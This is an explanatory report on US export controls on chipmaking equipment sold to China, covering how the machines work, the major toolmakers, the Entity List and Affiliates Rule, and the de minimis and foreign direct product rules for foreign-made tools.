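# US Export Controls on Chipmaking Equipment and What They Require of Foreign Suppliers

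## Chipmaking equipment, its makers and their restricted Chinese customers

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States applies them to chipmaking equipment, the machines that manufacture semiconductors, to slow China's production of advanced chips. Only a few companies build the most important machines, and one of the largest is Dutch and another is Japanese. When the US government lists a Chinese chip factory as a restricted buyer, the listing binds US sellers directly but may leave Dutch and Japanese sellers free to supply the factory.

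Such sales are often legal. In 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published an investigation of the five largest equipment makers. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* described the sales in the investigation as made "without breaking the law", but the committee itself did not examine whether anyone had complied with export rules, and it accused no company of a violation.

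### How the machines make a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, and a machine called a track coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto that coating. The track then develops the coating, much like a photograph, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. Cleaning machines remove the residue. Inspection and measurement machines, which the trade calls process control, find defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. The cycle repeats dozens of times, and the committee counts over a hundred different pieces of equipment used to make a single chip.

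Lithography sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be. The textbook relation is

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ stands for everything else about the process. Advanced dry lithography uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres (nm), with air between lens and wafer, and its aperture tops out at about 0.93. DUV immersion lithography uses the same light but puts a film of purified water in the gap. That raises the aperture to 1.35 and, for the same k₁, shrinks the smallest feature by about a third. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography cuts the wavelength to 13.5 nm. Even with the lower aperture of the standard EUV machine, 0.33, its features come out about three and a half times finer than those of immersion.

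EUV light is very hard to produce and handle. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to generate the light, which mirrors have to steer because almost every material absorbs it. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. DUV immersion is therefore the most advanced lithography China can buy.

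An immersion machine can print finer patterns than the formula suggests, because a fab can split one layer's pattern across two, three or four exposures. This technique, multi-patterning, let the Chinese chipmaker SMIC sell 7 nm-class chips in 2022 without any EUV machine. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that SMIC's next process, at 5 nm, costs 40 to 50 percent more than its Taiwanese equivalent, with as few as one chip in five usable. It also estimates that the 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. That figure looks like a ceiling, because it assumes 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, which a machine rated at 275 wafers an hour would reach only if it never stopped.

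Chipmaking machines have to stop for maintenance, so the seller keeps a role long after the sale. According to the institute, DUV immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site in China. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous industry writer @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are running in China and asks what would become of them if ASML had to withdraw parts and service. Other equipment creates a similar dependence. In the committee's view, a fab cannot keep its production lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with its suppliers. A sale of equipment therefore leads to years of further transactions, each of which a government could in principle control.

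### The toolmakers

The committee estimates that five companies, which it calls the toolmakers, hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market.

| Toolmaker | Home country | Main equipment | Rivals among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most kinds, except lithography and tracks | KLA, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
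| KLA | United States | Inspection and other process control | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Tracks, etching, deposition, cleaning | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | None in its main line |

Three smaller Japanese names also matter: Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, chiefly for older generations of chip, and SCREEN specialises in wafer cleaning.

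If US rules stop Lam from selling an etching machine to a Chinese fab, Tokyo Electron may well have a comparable machine to offer, so the American company can lose the order while the fab still gets the equipment. ASML competes with US firms only in its smaller product lines, and no US company makes a competing lithography machine. An ASML sale to a listed fab therefore takes little business from an American rival, though it may do more than any other single purchase to expand what the fab can make. The complaint about unfair competition applies mainly to Tokyo Electron, while the security complaint applies to both companies.

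### The Chinese customers

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, meaning that it makes chips other companies design. It is also the country's most advanced producer of logic chips, which do the computing. Its best-known customer is Huawei, the telecommunications company that has become China's leading chip designer. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, a computer's working memory, and plans to expand into high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors need.

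The other three are newer and less well known. SwaySure, in Shenzhen, is a DRAM venture. SiEn, in Qingdao, makes older-generation chips such as power devices. Pengxinxu, also in Shenzhen, is listed in official papers as PST or PXX. The committee considers it part of Huawei's supply network but doesn't say what it makes. Pengxinxu is easily confused with its sister company Pengxinwei (PXW), which focuses on advanced logic.

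According to the committee, an investment arm of the Shenzhen city government owns SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengxinwei, as well as SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that hopes to replace ASML and the others. SiEn's documented link to Huawei is looser; Huawei once held serious talks about investing in it. In October 2024 the committee's leaders wrote that Huawei's secret network "appears to include" the three firms, and a year later the committee called them "inextricably linked" with Huawei. The public evidence for the stronger wording is largely ownership records and press reports, which show common ownership more clearly than they show who directs the firms.

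SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn each ranked among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, and CXMT bought from four of the five.

The committee calls all six "restricted entities", a term it uses for any company on one of three US government lists and for known affiliates of such companies. The lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List, which governs exports; the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies; and a Treasury list that limits investment. A company can be restricted in this sense and still be able to buy US equipment. The committee counts CXMT as restricted because the Pentagon named it a Chinese military company in January 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, updated on 2 December 2026, describes it as still absent from the Entity List and able to buy US equipment.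 CXMT was also able to raise money freely, and its share sale in Shanghai in July 2026 reportedly brought in $8.6 billion.

### Why Washington wants to limit the sales

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most US export controls, including those on chipmaking equipment. In a rule in the Federal Register (2023), it justified the controls on the grounds that advanced chips, and the equipment essential to making them, are critical for weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, supercomputing, AI and high-tech surveillance. A further rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on equipment to "impair the capability" of certain countries and companies to produce such chips. A country that can make its own chips no longer needs to import them, and equipment controls make it harder to gain that ability. In *Protecting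 the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025, Chris McGuire ranked these controls among the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China.

The House Select Committee on the CCP warned in its *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) that China's equipment purchases would help it supply chips to Russia's military. It also warned that, with its own chip industry, China would have less to fear from US sanctions if it threatened Taiwan. These concerns apply to ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, which is partly why Congress has pressed for broader controls than BIS has adopted.

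The main objection to the controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October 2026 against a bill to tighten them, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. ASML has an interest in the matter, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the effect is plausible. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, while US controls tightened. But Beijing's 2015 industrial roadmap, which came well before the broad controls, called for domestically made immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, so China would have pursued substitutes anyway.

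How soon China can replace foreign equipment depends on the machine. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, found Chinese firms strong in etching and deposition but making only about five immersion lithography machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. China's EUV prototype had produced no chips. Cutting off foreign lithography equipment, at least, would hurt Chinese chipmakers for some years.

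### Licences, thresholds and two kinds of control

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items "subject to the EAR", meaning goods, software and technology within US export jurisdiction, wherever in the world they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export as a shipment out of the United States, and a re-export as a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Handing over controlled technology to a foreign national can count as either. A licence is the bureau's permission for a transaction the rules would otherwise forbid.

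Re-export rules matter to toolmakers with factories in several countries. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to a $252 million civil penalty over 56 unlawful re-exports to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary, according to the Congressional Research Service. Shipping a machine built in the Netherlands to Shanghai also counts as a re-export under US law if the machine is subject to the EAR.

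BIS aims its equipment controls chiefly at production of what it calls advanced-node chips. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, in nanometres, is a rough label for how sophisticated a chip is and no longer the measured size of any part of it. The legal definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, and the committee summarises the thresholds as follows:

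- logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or below;
- NAND flash with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (vertical connections through the chip) per die.

A DRAM chip crosses the threshold if it meets any one of three tests. The logic threshold is set where manufacturers moved from flat transistors to more complex, three-dimensional ones, and it doesn't cover most of the world's logic production. The memory thresholds cover more, because memory makers upgrade their fabs continually, so lines that were at the frontier around 2020 now account for most of China's memory output. A company can also adjust its product to stay under a threshold, as CXMT reportedly did after BIS first set thresholds in October 2022.

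A control can take one of two forms. A country-wide control requires a licence for every buyer in China, and Washington applies it to more than three dozen types of equipment that only advanced production needs. The other form covers only named buyers, such as a fab on the Entity List, or particular uses, such as a production line above the thresholds. It applies to much of the "node-agnostic" equipment, which fabs use for both old and new chips.

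Controls on node-agnostic machines are limited to certain buyers and uses because a country-wide ban would also affect production of the plain chips in cars, appliances and factory equipment, and toolmakers would lose far more business. But these narrower controls depend on knowing who the buyer is and how the machine will be used after delivery. BIS concluded that some of the companies it listed in September 2025 had been passing controlled equipment to SMIC.

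US rules required a licence for ASML's older immersion machine, the NXT:1980i, only at certain advanced fabs, although it can make 7 nm chips at any fab. After the Dutch government restricted the newer models for all of China in late 2023, Chinese orders for those models fell to zero, and orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said the machines were for older chips. That may be true of many of them, since the NXT:1980i is a normal choice for a 28 nm fab, but the order figures can't confirm or disprove it. The committee concludes that only country-wide controls will work. Business Standard (2026) reported that by February 2026 lawmakers were asking the administration how it planned to win allied support for such controls.

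## What an Entity List entry prohibits and whom it covers

The Entity List is the main US control on named buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes it, but the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury have seats. According to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the committee adds a company by majority vote but removes or changes an entry only by unanimous vote.

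The committee can add a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It doesn't have to find that anyone broke a law. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, for example, BIS listed YMTC in December 2022 because of the risk that it would pass American technology to Hikvision, a maker of surveillance equipment.

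### What needs a licence

Each entry has one column for the licence requirement and another for the review policy. The licence requirement column lists the items a seller may not export, re-export or transfer within a country without permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Some entries cover only items on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods, software and technology that BIS considers sensitive. Others cover "all items subject to the EAR", which includes goods as ordinary as American-made screws. BIS's *Entity List* guidance gives the example of an item classed as EAR99, meaning that it is subject to the EAR but not on the Control List. A seller could normally send such an item to the buyer's country without a licence, but needs one if the buyer's entry has the broader wording.

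Exporters can ship many controlled goods without applying for a licence, under standing permissions called licence exceptions. Almost none of these exceptions are available for listed companies.

The licence requirement applies when a listed company is the purchaser, the intermediate consignee (an agent or forwarder that receives the goods on the way), the ultimate consignee or the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) rewrote the rule in August 2020 to make clear that it covers purchasers and intermediate consignees. For example, if a listed trading company orders a US-made cleaning machine for an unlisted fab, the seller needs a licence. The bureau can also list an address without a company name if it sees a high risk that goods sent there will end up with someone else. The requirement then applies to every company using that address.

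These restrictions apply only to items subject to the EAR, so the maker of a machine outside US jurisdiction needs no US licence to send it to a listed fab. An entry also doesn't freeze the company's assets, and it doesn't by itself stop an American firm from buying the company's chips or talking to its managers, as long as no controlled technology is transferred. The Treasury's main sanctions list, by contrast, bars US persons from any dealings with the property of the people and companies on it. Commentators often call the Entity List a blacklist, which makes it sound closer to the Treasury's sanctions than it is.

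The review policy column describes how BIS will treat a license application. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each proposed sale on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they expect to refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Companies on the same list can therefore have very different chances of approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described a presumption of denial as the general policy but added that "exporters can always apply for a license".

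### The Pentagon and Treasury lists

The select committee's term "restricted entity" combines the Entity List with two others that have quite different effects.

| List | Kept by | Main direct effect | Does the listing itself require an export licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce (BIS) | Sellers need a licence for specified items subject to the EAR | Yes |
| Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Pentagon | The Pentagon may not contract directly with the company | No |
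| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | US persons may not make certain investments in the company | No |

Being on the Pentagon's list may still discourage customers, banks and suppliers from dealing with a company, and further restrictions could follow from June 2027, according to the electronics trade publication Evertiq (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) warned that companies on the list are also more likely to be added to the Treasury's. But a toolmaker that sells a machine to a company on either list needs an export licence only if some other rule requires one.

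The most important case is CXMT, which is on the Pentagon's list but not on the Entity List. In February 2026 the Pentagon issued an update that would have removed CXMT and YMTC, but withdrew it (Caixin Global, 2026). The next update, on 8 June 2026, named 188 companies, including CXMT, YMTC and SMIC (TechInsights, *Compliance Monitor Commentary*, 2026). By the end of August CXMT had gone to court to be removed from the list.

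CXMT's omission from the Entity List has become politically contentious. *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported growing criticism in Congress of the administration's refusal to list dozens of Chinese companies. On the same day, 12 November, Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce to deny CXMT access to American technology (Reuters, *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*, 2026). A company's absence from the Entity List is therefore poor evidence that officials have no concerns about it.

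American toolmakers may still need a licence to sell to CXMT, because BIS's separate controls on advanced-node production apply whether or not a fab's owner is on the Entity List. The select committee observed that fabs above the thresholds are typically on the list too, and called CXMT the major exception. Whether a sale to CXMT needs a licence therefore depends on the machine and on what the production line makes. A seller might need a licence for a cleaning machine on a DRAM line above the threshold but not for the same machine on an older line.

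### SMIC after its listing

SMIC's case shows how much the review policy can matter. When BIS listed the company in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Everything else got case-by-case review. Much chipmaking equipment works across nodes, so the words "uniquely required" made the presumption of denial narrow. On a natural reading, an etching machine that works at both 28 nm and 7 nm is not uniquely required for either, so it would have received case-by-case review even if SMIC could use it for its most advanced products.

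The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licence records from two toolmakers it did not name. The records cover applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates.

| Applicant and period | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | 196 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 | 66 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

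BIS approved 149 of the 262 applications (57 percent) and denied 27 (10 percent). Of those it either approved or denied, it approved 85 percent. BIS can also return an application without action, for instance when it finds that the sale needs no licence, and such a return is not a refusal.

These numbers are easy to over-interpret because they count applications without giving their values, and a single application could cover many SMIC affiliates. The data didn't specify the items, but the committee thought the approved exports may have been equipment for older chips and were "very likely not" advanced equipment. Toolmakers had little reason to apply for sales they expected BIS to refuse, which would raise the approval rate. A licence also doesn't prove that a sale took place.

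Still, the figures do show that a toolmaker could lawfully supply SMIC after the listing, with BIS's written permission. Sales to SMIC are therefore not in themselves a sign of a violation, even by an American company. Applied Materials paid its 2026 penalty over shipments that reached SMIC without the required licence.

### The Affiliates Rule

Large chipmakers are groups of companies, so it matters which of them an entry covers. Until September 2025 BIS used a "legally distinct" standard. An entry covered a listed company's branches in the same country, even those trading under another name, but not subsidiaries that were separate legal persons, unless BIS listed them too. BIS worried that listed companies could keep creating new firms to get around the controls, forcing it to keep adding entries.

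The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended each entry to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50 percent. BIS adds up the stakes of all the listed owners and counts both direct and indirect ownership. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions practice because, BIS said, exporters already ran checks to that standard.

The rule comes with a worked example:

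1. Company A is on the Entity List. Its entry covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. It owns 35 percent of Company C.
2. Company B is also listed, but its entry covers only items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. It owns 15 percent of Company C.
3. Company C is not listed. Listed owners hold 35 + 15 = 50 percent of it, so the restrictions apply to C. Where the owners' terms differ, BIS applies the strictest, which here are A's. The result would be the same if A held 15 percent and B held 35.
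4. Company C owns 50 percent of Company D, so the restrictions apply to D as well.

BIS applies the 50 percent test separately at each link in an ownership chain instead of multiplying the percentages. A and B together own half of C, so C is covered and counts as a restricted owner in its own right. C owns half of D, so D is covered too, even though A and B together have an economic interest of only 25 percent in it. The footnotes on an owner's entry also apply to its affiliates, including the Footnote 5 marking that brings some foreign-made machines under US control.

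The committee that decides on listings can exempt individual affiliates, and affiliates can request an exemption. BIS expected the change to the Entity List to produce about 170 more licence applications a year. That is few for such a broad rule, and it may mean that BIS expected most sellers to drop affected customers rather than apply.

The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. The suspension followed a meeting between President Trump and President Xi in Busan, South Korea, and a White House fact sheet of 1 November. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) described the suspension as one side of an exchange. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, the "legally distinct" standard therefore applies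 again, and a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed fab is not covered unless it has its own entry. The 50 percent test will return in January unless BIS acts again.

### Sister companies and state owners

Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would leave a large gap. It extends restrictions from a listed entity to the companies that entity owns, but not to the entity's owner or to sister companies under the same owner.

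The Shenzhen fabs SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengxinwei are sister companies under one state-owned investment group. BIS listed Pengxinwei in December 2022 but did not list SwaySure and Pengxinxu until December 2024. During those two years, American toolmakers did not need a licence under the Entity List to supply the two unlisted fabs, and some sales may have moved to them from fabs already listed. The Affiliates Rule would not have extended Pengxinwei's listing to the other two, because Pengxinwei did not own them. The rule also would not cover the next fab the investment group sets up, unless a listed owner, whether the group itself or another entity, held at least half of it.

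BIS could list a state owner, which would extend the restrictions to every foreign company in which that owner held at least half, whatever its business, except any the review committee exempted. Listing a city government with a broad portfolio could therefore restrict far more companies than listing a fab.

The same problem arises with CXMT, whose corporate group looks private. CXMT's sister company, Changxin Jidian (Beijing) Memory Technology, or CXJD, is a customer of all five toolmakers and was on none of the three lists when the select committee reported in October 2025. Changxin Technology Group ultimately owns both companies, and the committee believes they support each other's work. The committee wants BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List. If BIS listed only CXMT, the Affiliates Rule would not cover CXJD unless CXMT, alone or with other listed companies, owned at least half of it. Listing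 the parent would be a surer way to cover both.

Lowering the ownership threshold, on which BIS has invited public comment, would help with minority stakes but not with sister companies. The select committee proposed a broader rule that would automatically restrict any subsidiary or affiliate of a listed Chinese fab, with no 50 percent test. It also noted that Chinese companies can cooperate without any formal corporate link, which no ownership rule can address. McGuire (2025) told Congress that measures aimed at individual companies can't by themselves keep up with China's pace of construction and complex corporate structures. The Shenzhen case supports him, at least on timing, since two years passed between the first listing and the later ones.

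### What a seller has to find out

If a company ships a controlled item to a listed buyer without a licence, BIS can hold it strictly liable, even if nobody at the company noticed that the buyer was listed. Many of the controls on how items are used instead apply when the seller has "knowledge", for example that a machine will go to an advanced production line.

Part 772 of the EAR defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts, so a toolmaker gains no protection by deciding not to ask.

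The duty to ask usually begins with a red flag, BIS's term for a warning sign in a transaction. An example is an order for equipment that doesn't suit the chips a fab claims to make. When there is a red flag, the seller has to investigate and resolve the doubt before shipping. Otherwise, it may generally rely on what the customer tells it.

The Affiliates Rule made this duty much heavier. Sellers had to establish who owned their customers, with strict liability for mistakes. BIS acknowledged that the government's consolidated screening list, which exporters use to check names, would no longer include every company subject to the restrictions. It added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for cases where a seller knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't work out how much. The seller then had to determine the share, find a licence exception or apply for a licence. Applicants had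 to describe the checks they had made and why those checks had failed. BIS also treated a listed company's significant minority stake in a customer, or board members shared between the two, as a red flag that called for further checks but did not automatically trigger restrictions.

Red Flag 29 is suspended along with the rest of the rule, but the older duties remain. If a toolmaker knows that an unlisted subsidiary will pass a US-made machine to its listed parent, the parent is the end user and the sale needs a licence under the ordinary Entity List rules. Proving what the toolmaker knew is hard, especially when the order comes through a dealer in a third country. The select committee asked BIS to enforce the knowledge standard more firmly in those cases.

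### Letters about named fabs

BIS can also remove the doubt by sending the seller an "is-informed" letter, which notifies that particular company that certain shipments now need a licence. BIS doesn't have to write a general rule or list the buyer, and a seller that has received the letter can hardly claim it didn't know. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted that the Applied Materials case followed such a letter from 2020.

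In April 2026 Commerce sent letters about two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* relied on unnamed sources, who believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. Commerce declined to comment. One facility, Fab 6 in Shanghai, has 28/22 nm technology, according to the website of Huali Microelectronics, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business. The other, 8a, was apparently still under construction. US officials suspected that both might make China's most advanced chips. Huali was reportedly preparing a 7 nm process at its Shanghai plant, with research support from SiCarrier, and planned to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

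FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the letters as an immediate ban. Legally, such letters impose a licence requirement, though the recipients had to stop the shipments unless BIS gave permission.

Fab 6 illustrates why BIS might prefer a letter to an Entity List entry. The plant's published technology is 28/22 nm, above the 16/14 nm threshold for logic chips, so a toolmaker could reasonably have taken it for an ordinary customer. With a letter, BIS could act quickly on its own information about the planned 7 nm line, before the equipment was in place and without restricting everything else Hua Hong does.

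A letter has the disadvantage of binding only the companies that receive it. In 2022 BIS sent similar letters to the same three American toolmakers about advanced Chinese fabs, and later turned those restrictions into rules for the whole industry. Under the Trump administration, it has not always followed letters with industry-wide rules. Chris McGuire welcomed the Hua Hong letters but argued, in remarks quoted by The Standard, that they would have an effect only if they also covered shipments from the American companies' overseas subsidiaries. Even then, Hua Hong might be able to buy replacement machines from Chinese or other foreign suppliers.

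## When equipment made abroad falls under US law

Since the Entity List restricts only items subject to the EAR, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker with an order from a listed fab first has to work out whether its machine is one. The tests are in BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the regulations that defines their scope. Together with the licence rules they come down to five questions:

1. Is the machine of US origin, or will it be in the United States at any point on its way to the buyer? If so, it is subject to the EAR; go to question 5.
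2. If the machine is foreign-made, does controlled US content make up more than 25 percent of its value? If so, it is subject to the EAR; go to question 5. For some equipment a single American chip is enough; in that case go to question 4.
3. Does a foreign direct product rule cover the machine because of the technology, software or equipment behind it? If one of the two equipment rules of December 2024 does, go to question 4. If an older rule does, go to question 5.
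4. Does the shipment come from an exempted country? If so, the seller usually needs no licence under the December 2024 rules.
5. Does the buyer, the destination or the use trigger a licence requirement?

If the answer to all of the first three questions is no, the seller doesn't need a US licence for the machine, whoever the buyer is, although separate rules may limit what American staff can do. If the answer to any of them is yes, the machine is under US jurisdiction, but BIS warns that this doesn't necessarily mean it needs a licence. For example, an American coffee machine is subject to the EAR anywhere in the world, but it can be sold to almost anyone without a licence.

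Equipment made in the United States remains subject to the EAR however long it has been abroad. If a Japanese fab uses a California-built etching machine for ten years and a dealer then resells it from Osaka to a listed Chinese fab, the dealer needs a licence. The EAR also cover everything inside the United States, including goods in transit between two other countries. A Dutch machine that stops in Chicago on its way to Shanghai is therefore covered, even if nothing in it is American.

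### The 25 percent rule

The de minimis rule leaves a foreign-made machine outside US jurisdiction when controlled American content accounts for only a small part of its value:

US content (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made machine × 100

The threshold is 25 percent for China, and a machine at exactly 25 percent is not covered. For a few embargoed countries, such as Cuba and Iran, it is 10 percent.

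An American component, whatever its price, counts as "controlled" content only if its supplier would need a licence to send it on its own to the country where the machine is going. BIS tells companies to ignore part 744 of the regulations, which includes the Entity List rules, when they decide which components count. So an ordinary American pump needs a licence if its maker ships it directly to SMIC, but it adds nothing to the controlled content of a Dutch machine sold to SMIC.

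Suppose a Japanese toolmaker sells two etching machines at $20 million each. Each contains $8 million of American parts, or 40 percent of its price.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| All American parts | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Parts that need no licence for China | $3.1 million | $2.9 million |
| Controlled US content | $4.9 million | $5.1 million |
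| Share of price | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| Subject to the EAR under this rule? | No | Yes |

All of machine B, including its Japanese parts, is subject to the EAR. If the buyer's Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the toolmaker needs a US licence to deliver the machine.

Small changes can alter the result. A $500,000 discount on machine A would raise the share to 25.1 percent ($4.9 million ÷ $19.5 million), and machine A would be covered too. BIS requires fair market values, so a toolmaker can't rely on artificial prices between affiliated companies. But companies do the calculation themselves, using figures that outsiders can rarely check.

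A part counts as incorporated if it is essential to the machine's functioning, customarily included in the sale and shipped with the machine. Bundled American software can also count, though the seller has to assess all but the least sensitive software separately. The technology used to design the machine doesn't count, so an etcher built in Japan from Japanese parts has no US content under this rule, even if all its design drawings came from California.

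### Equipment with no threshold

For certain goods, BIS sets no minimum for American content, so any amount of the specified content makes the whole item subject to US export controls. Three provisions of this kind concern chipmaking equipment.

The oldest provision applies to a class of immersion lithography machines, including ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, when they are for making advanced logic chips. It doesn't apply if the country that first exported the machine has that type on its own control list. According to BIS, Japan listed such equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The provision therefore no longer covers machines first exported from either country.

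BIS added the other two rules in December 2024, and both apply to machines that contain a US-origin chip. For the advanced equipment under country-wide control, the chip brings the machine under US law if it is going to any buyer in China, unless the exporter qualifies for an exemption. For most other fab equipment, the chip does so if the buyer is a Footnote 5 entity or if the seller knows that a Chinese fab will use the machine to make advanced logic or DRAM chips. BIS was also extending the direct product rules to machines with foreign chips made on American equipment, and it wanted machines with American chips to face the same controls.

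### From Huawei's chips to chipmaking equipment

A direct product is the immediate result of using a particular technology or piece of software. Each foreign direct product rule has two parts, and an item has to meet both for the rule to apply. The first part is the product scope, which describes the item and how it was made. The second is a destination, such as China, or a set of end users.

Foreign-made equipment can meet a product scope in two long-established ways. The manufacturer may have used specified American technology or software, for instance by building a machine from American engineering drawings, or its plant may depend on a "major component" that is itself a direct product of such technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including test equipment. If a Japanese factory can't finish its etchers without a tester based on the specified American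 technology, the etchers can meet the product scope even if their design is entirely Japanese.

BIS used this approach against Huawei in 2020. Huawei designed its own chips but relied on foreign foundries to make them, so it could still get finished chips despite a ban on American supplies. BIS's guidance page, *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, dates the licence requirement for companies marked with Footnote 1 on the Entity List to August 2020. Under that rule, a chip is subject to the EAR if a marked company orders it and a Taiwanese foundry makes it on an American machine.

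The Footnote 1 rule covers any type of item that meets its test. It was applied to Seagate's hard drives, and it can also apply to an etching machine. BIS (2022) moved this rule and the older direct product rule into section 734.9, where the current versions are.

In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a similar rule for companies marked with Footnote 4 and applied it to 28 Chinese entities that were already listed. It also introduced direct product rules for advanced computing chips and supercomputers. None of these rules was written specifically for chipmaking equipment.

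The equipment rules came two years later, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS considered its earlier controls effective but found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign equipment that was made with American technology or contained components that depended on it. BIS created one rule based on the equipment's destination and another based on its buyer. Companies had to comply with both from 31 December 2024.

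| Rule | Who or where the buyer is | Foreign-made items covered | Can one foreign-made chip bring in the machine? | Exemption for the 33 countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Marked Huawei companies | Any item that meets the technology or plant test | No | No |
| Footnote 4 (2022) | Other marked companies | Any item that meets the technology or plant test | No | No |
| Destination rule (2024) | Anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo | Advanced equipment under country-wide control | Yes | Yes |
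| Footnote 5 (2024) | Marked companies, and since then certain advanced fabs | Most other fab equipment | Yes | Yes |

At first, few companies carried the new footnote. In the accompanying listing rule, BIS gave the footnote to nine of the 140 entities being added to the Entity List and to some existing entries.

BIS has since extended the Footnote 5 rule to companies at any fab in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not they are on the Entity List. The rule could therefore cover CXMT's most advanced DRAM lines, although CXMT is not listed. The extension does not include NAND, so whether the rule covers a flash memory maker still depends on whether the company has a Footnote 5 designation.

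### How one chip can bring in a whole machine

For the two equipment rules BIS added another way to meet the product scope. A machine now qualifies if it merely contains something that came from a plant with the right kind of US-based equipment. Here is how that could happen with a Japanese etcher:

1. An American toolmaker builds a deposition machine with its own technology.
2. A foundry in Taiwan installs that machine and uses it to make a simple controller chip.
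3. A Japanese supplier puts the chip on a circuit board that regulates gas flow.
4. The Japanese toolmaker fits the board into an etcher and sells it for $20 million.

The chip brings the etcher within the product scope even if it costs $2, one ten-millionth of the etcher's price. It does so even though it was made in Taiwan and therefore isn't US content under the de minimis rule. American equipment used to assemble, package or test the chip would have the same effect, because BIS counts those steps as part of production.

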